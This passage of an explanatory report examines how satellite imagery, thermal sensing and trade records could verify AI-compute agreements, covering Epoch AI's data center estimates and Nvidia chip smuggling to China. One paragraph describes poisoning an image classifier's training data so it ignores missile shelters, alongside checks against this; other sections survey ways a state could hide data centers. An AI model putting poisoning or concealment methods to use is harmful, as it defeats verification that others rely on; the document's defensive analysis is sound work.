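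Formal standards might also help analysts get public funding. But skeptics fear that regulating the field as a profession would narrow the range of people in it and lead to fewer unexpected discoveries. The correction at Al-Hasakah depended on an anonymous blog reader, who would not have belonged to such a profession.

### Forged images and automated searches

Governments have published altered satellite images. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defense ministry released images that it said implicated Ukraine. Two years later, Lewis and three colleagues reported on Arms Control Wonk that the ministry had altered some of them. During the 2026 Iran war, by contrast, reporters found that the images Iranian state-affiliated media published of damaged American bases were genuine.

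A new satellite image would expose a building forged in an earlier image, but not a forged truck, because a real truck might have driven away by then. An analyst who receives an image from a stranger should therefore look for the original in a satellite company's archive, or for another satellite's image from the same day.

States can also deceive analysts without altering any images. CSIS describes extensive camouflage and deception at North Korean missile bases. At Krichev-6, workers poured a large concrete pad and then covered it with dirt. A genuine image taken a week later would have shown only bare ground. China's old decoy silos were real objects, so a second image would have confirmed their presence without revealing that they were fake.

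Analysts may increasingly use AI to search for sites, because satellites produce more images than people can examine. Jingjie He (2026), in *The emerging AI battlespace*, identifies the volume of images as a continuing problem for arms control and warns against assuming that AI understands the world as humans do. Al-Sayed and colleagues note that there are few well-labeled examples for training a program to recognize nuclear sites. Before the discovery at Yumen, a program could have learned from only a few dozen known silos in China. A program trained to find Jilantai's rectangular shelters might have missed the round ones at Ordos.

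Missile sites are so rare that even an accurate program would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 60 of the 120,000 sharp images needed to cover China show missile silos, and a program flags 95 percent of those and 1 percent of the others. It would flag 57 images with silos and about 1,200 without, so fewer than 1 in 20 alarms would be real. The program would still be very useful, because an analyst could examine about 1,260 images instead of 120,000. But she could not treat an alarm as a finding, and the same problem affects searches for data centers.

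An adversary could also try to corrupt the program. Al-Sayed and colleagues mention data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples in a program's training data. If enough pictures of missile shelters were labeled "greenhouse", the program might learn to ignore the shelters. Analysts could check for this by testing the program on known sites that were not in its training data, and by having people search a random sample of the images it did not flag.

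In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because officials acted on a chatbot's answer before checking it. An analyst at a special operations command had used the chatbot to help prepare an intelligence report, which said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and found the error, according to a CNN story republished by nuclear-news as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The public did not learn about the incident until September.

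## What satellite images can show about AI data centers

A large AI data center can use as much electricity as a city, and almost all of it ends up as heat. The machines that remove this heat usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph them. Epoch AI, the research group that traces who owns the world's AI chips, has used this to build a public database of large data centers. The group's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argues that it is hard to hide the massive chillers that stop billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating. The database is the nearest equivalent so far to the search for China's missile silos, but it mostly contains measurements of sites that companies or newspapers had already revealed.

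### From a picture to a number of chips

Epoch AI's researchers usually read about a data center before they find it in satellite images. According to their *Methodology*, leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. For example, the *New York Times* alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Knowing that some of these were in Madison County, the researchers searched images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Decker Eveleth similarly recognized the silos at Yumen because he knew what the shelters at Jilantai looked like, but he had to search an area much larger than a county.

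From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI identifies data centers by three features together. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, either on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the building's sides. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, typically looks like a gray slab covered with electrical equipment, although in China it is often inside its own building. Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and finish a roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters of ground or less.

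They then convert the cooling equipment into power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers and network equipment can use. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity by comparing its fans and the floor space it covers with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow listed in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

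The number of chips follows from the power:

chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for servers and network)

For some types of chip, Epoch AI uses a combined overhead factor of 1.74. A chip that draws 1 kilowatt would need 1.74 kilowatts in total, so 100 megawatts would run about 57,000 of them. The images don't show which chips are inside. Unless the company has disclosed the type, the researchers infer it from who owns the site and which chips that company was buying about three months earlier. They then convert the total into equivalents of Nvidia's H100.

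In theory, the cooling estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, their model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. They think 80 percent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But they adjusted the model to fit some of the comparison figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

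Misidentifying equipment can cause a bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake at a smaller site might have produced a believable number.

Checking an estimate against other evidence makes mistakes easier to catch. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. In June 2026, it checked Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, in three ways. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW, while a company filing implied at least 830 MW.

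### How much AI compute the database covers

When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of all the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. By November 18, 2026, it covered 96 sites. Of these, 76 were at least partly running and 20 were under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*. By the end of that month, the database covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW.

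Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026, the database covered 46 percent of the AI compute in use worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is probably missing because the researchers prioritize the largest sites and generally leave out those that opened before 2024, not because it is hidden. The wide interval is a bigger problem for anyone checking a declaration. Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing the compute it has located with an estimate of all AI chips sold, and that comparison is too imprecise to show whether a state has left one data center off its list.

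### Data centers in China

Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, shows only three Chinese sites among 86, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI now lists at least five Chinese sites, with a combined IT power of about 875 MW.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is the most detailed study, covering Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye estimated that four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

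In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI also used images to work out which buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had colored ghosts around them, a sign that the blades were moving. Epoch AI also mentions cars parked outside one building. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use.

Cottier and Bye estimated that these three held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Part of the uncertainty comes from sources other than the images. For example, Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of the server space is occupied, a figure reported for the whole district.

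The researchers also searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is useful evidence of how much compute China has where people expect to find it, but much weaker evidence about hidden sites, because a government that wanted to conceal a data center could avoid the hubs. Huawei's campus was not a secret, since an official ceremony preceded the clearing of the land in 2023.

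Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own commercial database lists more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 GW. The five Chinese sites that Epoch AI covers amount to less than 4 percent of that, although much of the rest is presumably used for other kinds of computing. An analyst looking for an undeclared AI data center would have to rule out a large share of those facilities.

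### Checking what companies announce

Satellite images work well for checking claims about construction. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not fully independent.

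On October 15, 2024, Khazna said that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day confirmed this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil. On April 21, 2025, the company said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the visible metal framework was only nearing completion in late August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also first promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

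The same comparison could work equally well on a government that misstated when it started or finished a building. But the author knew where to look. An image of the same place from May 2024, before the announcement, shows only storage units and two fenced construction yards next to a housing development, none of which would have made an analyst think of AI chips.

Analysts have also challenged claims about power. When Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, satellite images suggested that it had only 350 MW of cooling capacity, Tom's Hardware reported. Musk had a reason to exaggerate, as companies seeking investors and customers often do. A state hiding chips from an agreement would instead want to understate a site's power, and an understatement is harder to disprove. Missing chillers show that a site can't yet run at the power its owner claims, but extra chillers might be spares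 or meant for servers that haven't arrived.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, used aerial photographs to challenge Colossus 1, Musk's first Memphis data center, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built to run 200,000 AI chips. The photographs, taken in the spring of 2025, showed 35 gas turbines. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for only 15 temporary turbines. It began removing the others after public complaints, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

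The Federation calls the 35 turbines a clear violation. The photographs support the count, but as with North Korea's "undeclared" bases, it is harder to establish what the rules required. Whether xAI broke the law depends on what its permits and the local rules for temporary equipment allowed. The Law Center also contested the permit for the permanent turbines, in an appeal that Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists among its sources.

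Memphis is still an encouraging example, because an outside group's finding apparently led the owner to change what it was doing. But the group could fly a plane over the site only because flights there were allowed. China could refuse such a flight, although a sharp satellite image would also have shown the turbines. A count at one site also doesn't cover turbines at others. For Colossus 2, xAI installed turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, as Epoch AI noted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

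### How many chips could fit inside the margin of error

The Federation's study also tested how precisely a site's capacity can be estimated from its cooling equipment. For Colossus 1, Epoch AI calculated a range of about 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published figure of 300 MW. Epoch AI now estimates that the site has 340 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 276,000 H100s, or about 810 per megawatt. At that ratio, 200 to 500 MW would be equivalent to roughly 162,000 to 406,000 H100s.

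Suppose the owner declared 300 MW and the matching 244,000 H100s but actually had 500 MW. The images would be consistent with the declaration, even though it omitted about 162,000 H100s, eight times the 20,000 chips in the hypothetical undeclared building. If the range refers to the site's total power, including cooling, the declaration would omit around 116,000. Inspectors could still count these chips because they would be in a declared building, so the wide range matters most for sites that inspectors can't enter.

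In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1's capacity, which it described as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI considers this roughly consistent with its own figures. The match is only a partial check on what an analyst can learn from cooling equipment, because Epoch AI's estimate also drew on Musk's posts about how many chips he had installed.

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued that satellite images would be of limited use for tracking its spread. By the Federation's summary, they argued that images reveal little about how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation replies that images can't show chips under a roof but can still confirm visible construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

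Epoch AI's work has weakened the objection about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. The objection about chips is still strong, because the same amount of power can run very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a Chinese site with almost the same IT power as Huawei's at Horinger but well under half the compute. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another, for which even the chips' owner, ByteDance, is marked as speculative. The last column of this table divides Epoch AI's estimate of compute by its estimate of power:

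| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

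If Zhangbei held the same chips as Colossus 2, it could have the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s instead of 32,000, and its roof might look the same. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's data center in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Its estimate of the site's power fell only from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI made the cut because it now thought that many of the chips inside were H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Trade data may be better than images for identifying which chips a data center holds.

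Images taken during construction can reveal a little more. The Federation suggests that analysts might estimate the number of server rows from the foundations, before the roof goes on. Such images could also support a check that Baker and colleagues borrow from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors compare a building with its design to look for hidden rooms. An analyst with old images of the foundations could tell the inspectors if the plans seemed to leave something out.

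### Searching for sites that nobody has announced

An analyst who measures Colossus already knows that it is a data center. Someone searching for a hidden one will get mostly false alarms, as does a program that scans images for silos. Suppose a country has 10,000 large buildings, 20 of which contain undeclared AI data centers, and an analyst's method flags 90 percent of the hidden sites and 1 percent of the other buildings. It will flag 18 hidden sites and about 100 other buildings, so only about 15 percent of the alarms will be real.

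A second clue would help. If 80 percent of the hidden sites had a new substation, compared with 10 percent of the falsely flagged buildings, keeping only the buildings with new substations would leave 14 hidden sites and 10 false alarms. The improvement is this large only if the two clues are unrelated, and often they won't be. A cryptocurrency mine needs both heavy cooling and a large power supply, so it could show both clues. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

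The hypothetical detection rate of 90 percent may be too high or too low, depending on the size of the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. They caution that this is a single analysis and that nobody was trying to hide the data centers. The Federation is more pessimistic and doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers without knowing their locations, because the buildings may look too generic.

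Yumen was recognizable because of features that a data center mostly lacks:

| Feature | Silo field at Yumen | Large AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 120 sites across 1,110 km² | Sometimes a single building; 10,000 H100s fit in about 2,000 m² |
| Layout | A regular grid, with silos about 3 km apart | No standard layout |
| Surroundings | Open desert | Often an industrial area |
| Cover | Large domes during construction | An ordinary roof |
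| Similar structures | Wind farms | Warehouses, factories, cryptocurrency mines and other data centers |
| Time from first work to use | Several years | About four months for the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 |
| Signs of use | Missile loading, which is brief | Moving fans and heat for as long as it runs |
| Hidden contents | Up to one missile in each silo | An unknown number and type of chips |

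The shorter construction time could be especially troublesome. Work at Colossus 1 began in April 2024, and 100,000 H100s were running there by early September. If analysts took about 15 months to find a secret data center, as Eveleth did to find Yumen, a site built as quickly as Colossus 1 would have been running for almost 11 months by then.

The price of images also limits a search. According to the Federation, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, images of all of China would cost more than $140 million and would soon be out of date. Analysts would first have to look for changes in low-resolution images, as they did in China.

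Sentinel-2 images can reveal a data center on a new site because they show land being cleared for a large building. Converted buildings are harder to find. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory, and Colossus 2 began with a warehouse that xAI bought in March 2025. By late August, SemiAnalysis had counted 119 chillers at the warehouse, with a total capacity of about 200 MW. An analyst watching only for new buildings could have missed both sites. To find conversions, she would need sharper images of every large industrial building several times a year, because a coarse image might not show rows of chillers beside an old factory.

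### Small, scattered and underground sites

Smaller data centers have less distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 MW and usually has cooling towers or large chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that in the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and the cooling units at a site with 100 look like ordinary air conditioners.

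A state could divide 100,000 H100s among 100 sites that each looked like a supermarket from above. Training one large AI model across all of them would be harder than in a single building because the chips have to exchange data, although new training methods are reducing this problem. The state would also give analysts and whistleblowers a hundred chances to catch it. If each site had only a 2 percent chance of discovery, and the chances were independent, there would be about an 87 percent chance that somebody would find at least one, though finding one wouldn't reveal the others.

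A large data center may escape notice without being split into smaller sites. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious external fans, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space, but a state that valued secrecy over efficiency could keep using it. The design alone wouldn't be evidence of wrongdoing, because Amazon chose it for commercial reasons.

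Underground data centers already exist, including one in a Stockholm bunker, but they are an expensive niche, according to Miller (2026) in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers them a more likely way to evade an agreement than seabed sites, because technicians can reach the chips to repair them. A state could use an old mine, generate its own power and pass off the construction as mining. The paper considers it even easier to disguise a data center as an ordinary industrial building, since trucks could deliver equipment and workers could come and go without attracting attention.

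Analysts have often found tunnels at military sites by spotting the entrances and the rock piled outside. They can't see what is in the tunnels, and ordinary mines also produce piles of rock. Intelligence agencies also have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using to find secret data centers. Independent analysts would instead have to look for what an underground data center needs from the surface, such as power lines, fuel deliveries and a way to release heat.

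Data centers are hardest to find when a state combines several of these methods of concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its facilities, nobody can fully rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. A search that finds nothing should therefore reassure a rival more about very large sites than about small ones, and hardly at all about the clusters of just over 16 H100s that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover.

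### Looking for heat

Thermal satellites can detect warm equipment even at night, but until recently their images were too coarse for most buildings. Landsat 8, a US government satellite, records heat in pixels 100 meters wide, so a building of 2,000 square meters fills only a fifth of one pixel. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. At that resolution, the same building would fill about 160 pixels, enough to distinguish a warm roof from the chillers beside it.

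SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says thermal images can show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before its owner says so. SatVu sells the images, so outside tests would be more convincing, and the Federation lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research. But the idea is plausible because an AI data center must release heat while its chips run, whereas a loaded missile silo gives no comparable sign. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that data centers may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, unlike buildings that are heated or cooled only during working hours.

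Infrared satellite images could also expose a site that ordinary images miss. If they showed that a supposedly empty warehouse was warm every night, an analyst would have good reason to investigate. She would need several images, because clouds block infrared light and one warm night proves little. A state could make her task harder by placing the data center beside another source of heat, such as a steelworks. Even from a clear, steady signal, she could infer only that something inside was using a lot of power, and a cryptocurrency mine would look much the same.

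## What trade records can show about a country's AI chips

Trade records can help analysts work out which chips a data center contains and how many more the country keeps elsewhere. Satellite images can help them estimate how much power the data center uses, but don't show either of these things. A few companies design nearly all AI chips, most countries have to import them, and each sale can leave records with suppliers, shippers, customs offices and banks. Analysts had already learned to use such records when they studied how North Korea and other countries bought goods for their weapons programs.

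### Following goods to North Korea

C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, specializes in tracing sensitive technology around the world. Its 2017 report, *Risky Business*, used trade and company records to show that only 5,233 Chinese companies had traded with North Korea between 2013 and 2016. A few of them handled much of the business, so investigators could concentrate on a small number of people. Project Alpha, which began at King's College London in 2011 with British government support, taught exporters to recognize orders that might be for weapons programs. Its researchers also studied the companies that bought for Pakistan's nuclear and missile programs.

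From 2009, a United Nations panel of experts reported to the Security Council on how North Korea evaded sanctions. It drew on outside research as well as information from governments, and it could question states and companies directly. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and its mandate expired at the end of April. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries then formed their own monitoring team. Unlike the UN panel, the new team has no Chinese or Russian experts, so China and Russia can dismiss its findings more easily.

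In 2019, C4ADS published the route of two armored Mercedes limousines, luxury goods that UN sanctions ban from sale to North Korea. The cars left the Dutch port of Rotterdam in June 2018 in two sealed containers. Shipping records show that the containers went to Dalian in China, then Osaka in Japan, then Busan in South Korea, where the freighter DN5026 picked them up. The ship set out for the Russian port of Nakhodka on October 1 and stopped broadcasting its position for 18 days. During that gap, three North Korean cargo planes landed in nearby Vladivostok. In January 2019, limousines of the same type appeared in Pyongyang.

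The records cover most of this journey but not its end. The group suspected that the planes had carried the cars out of Russia but had no document showing such a flight. Smugglers take the most care to hide the illegal leg, and people who trace AI chips face the same problem.

### From limousines to chips

Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it normally denies these licenses. In 2024, C4ADS and the *New York Times* looked for chips that had reached China anyway. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organizations that were buying restricted Nvidia chips. Trade records also led it to a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers with such chips from Taiwan and had sent similar servers to a recipient in Beijing.

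All Eyes on Wagner, an open-source investigation group, describes another route through Vietnam in *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025). The group found six shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. One trail ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan and Vietnam to a company in Suzhou, China.

Analysts use several kinds of record, and each has a different gap:

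| Record | What it can show | Who can get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs entries for single shipments | Sender, recipient, goods and value | Anyone who pays a data company, but only for some countries | Smugglers can mislabel goods |
| National trade statistics | Total value by product and country | Anyone, usually for free | AI servers share product codes with ordinary ones |
| Tenders and contracts | Who wants which chips | Anyone who can open the website | A tender is not a delivery |
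| Company and loan filings | Owners, and hardware pledged to lenders | Often only local users or subscribers | Most chips never appear in one |
| Resale listings | Sellers and prices | Anyone who looks for them | Several sellers may offer the same chips |
| Manufacturers' sales | How many chips exist | Investors see revenue; only the companies have exact counts | Outsiders must guess the average price |

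Tenders often reveal a surprising amount. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, in which Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. One state-owned institute bought four Nvidia A100 chips for what it called a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University asked for two similar chips but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS keeps several of the underlying documents in its own files and supplies them on request, so readers who want to check that evidence have to ask the organization making the claims.

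The Chinese military has also been buying AI chips. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. In many cases, official military procurement channels had published notices naming Nvidia products. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, Reuters found that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which does military research, bought a server with eight A100 chips in July 2025.

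Other records show only that a deal took place. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* identified at least 23 Chinese partners of Nvidia that had won contracts with organizations under US sanctions for their military ties. But the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

These finds are good evidence that chips get through, but they don't show how many. In a September report, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That sum would buy fewer than 450 chips at the price the universities paid, about $30,000 each. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

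### A serial number in Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg traced a rack of Nvidia chips from its destination back to its manufacturer. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a bank loan. The loan documents gave the rack's serial number and its location in a Shanghai data center. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte would not say who first bought it.

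Bloomberg knew who had made the rack and where it ended up but not how it got there, just as C4ADS had known where the limousines started but not how they reached Pyongyang. The rack holds 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

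Loan documents may be more reliable than tenders, because the bank loses money if the hardware isn't there and so has a reason to check. A borrower could list a rack that doesn't exist to get a loan, but a genuine serial number makes that less likely.

The data center has ties to Alice Huang, who founded Megaspeed, a Singapore company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Shuoyao told Bloomberg that its dealings with Megaspeed were ordinary business. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have been in storage or on their way to a customer. Epoch AI counts them as allegedly diverted but allows that none of them may have gone to China.

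Outside analysts could get no further without private records, which governments can obtain. The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry responded to the allegations by checking with customs whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported its chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs.

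### Records that China can close

Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal in China. Chinese buyers may want to hide their purchases from the US government, but they have little reason to hide them from their own authorities, which helps explain why a university would name a restricted chip in a public tender. Under an AI agreement, the Chinese government might want to conceal chips. It controls the tender websites, company registers and customs statistics, so the records that have been most useful for detecting smuggling could be much less useful for detecting concealment by the state.

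China has already restricted some of these sources. In 2023, the financial data company Wind cut off many foreign users from Chinese company records, and CNKI, the country's main academic database, closed part of its collection to foreign universities. New state-secrets rules for Xinjiang, in force since March 2026, require officials to use AI to monitor flows of information, according to the group Human Rights in China (HRIC). Researchers also face personal risks. In December 2023, China sanctioned Nicole Morgret for work she had done as a C4ADS analyst (C4ADS's *State-Sponsored Persecution*).

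Closing every record would disrupt lending and public purchasing, though. Banks need to know whether a borrower has already pledged the same rack to another lender, and public tenders make it harder for officials to favor their friends. Bloomberg could still read the Shanghai loan documents in November 2026. Inspectors would notice if such records suddenly disappeared after China signed an agreement.

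American records have gaps too. Importers can ask US customs to keep their names out of the shipping manifests that data companies sell. A Chinese analyst who wanted to check an American declaration would learn more from large technology companies' reports to investors, but those usually give spending in dollars, not numbers of chips.

### How many chips have been smuggled to China

No one has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from known cases. The most influential early estimate is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper multiplies the number of smuggling vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year.

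The number of vendors and their average sales are both very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, which reuses both estimates, there were probably between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, and the average vendor sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Typical values, about 75 vendors with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000. CNAS ran many random combinations of the two numbers and got a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024.

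Epoch AI used a second method, collecting indictments and news reports about chips that had left legitimate supply chains. It counted the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, account for almost 90 percent of that total. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China.

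Epoch AI's researchers then had to guess how much smuggling had gone undetected. If outsiders detect 80 percent of it, 300,000 known chips imply a total of 375,000, but if they detect only 10 percent, the total is 3 million. The researchers considered rates across this range, with a median of 25 percent, and also allowed for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. They based the median, the most important number in the calculation, partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

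ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, takes a third approach. As Epoch AI explains, ChinaTalk's analyst started with the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it through 2025. The ranges in the table are 90 percent confidence intervals:

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Total through 2025, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | No estimate |
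| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, although they look consistent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for half of its calculation. All three also rely on much of the same journalism. If reporters in 2024 misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

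Customs statistics provide a more independent check because two countries record the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 100,000 chips at $32,000 each. Epoch AI describes the difference as consistent with smuggling, but Malaysian exporters might have listed Hong Kong or Singapore as the destination for goods that Chinese customs later recorded as Malaysian. Some of the servers may also have contained no AI chips.

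A sudden rise in trade is harder to interpret. In March 2025, Taiwan exported almost $1.9 billion in computer systems to Malaysia, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Some of these computers could have gone on to China, but companies were also building data centers in Malaysia. An analyst would have to compare the imports with the capacity of those data centers, which satellite images could help estimate.

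### Plans for 115,000 chips in the desert

In July 2025, Bloomberg published an investigation of data centers that Chinese companies planned to build in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. Its reporters examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, the plans called for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centers, with about 70 percent of the capacity at a single state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang.

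Bloomberg learned from the documents where to look. One of its reporters, James Mayger, traveled to Yiwu, and in the podcast transcript *China's Got Big Plans for AI -- In the Desert* (2025) he described it as very hard to get to. The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg confirmed there was a data center construction site on the edge of the desert. Pictures of the site could therefore show that the project had moved beyond planning.

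Bloomberg could not confirm that anybody had obtained the chips, despite the headline in The Asia Business Daily. Two former senior Biden administration officials estimated that China had only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips, less than a quarter of what the plans required. Most of the people Bloomberg interviewed said there was no agreed figure. The officials' estimate may well have been far too low, since the CNAS median for 2024 alone was more than five times as high. But a developer that wants cheap land and electricity also has a reason to announce more chips than it can buy.

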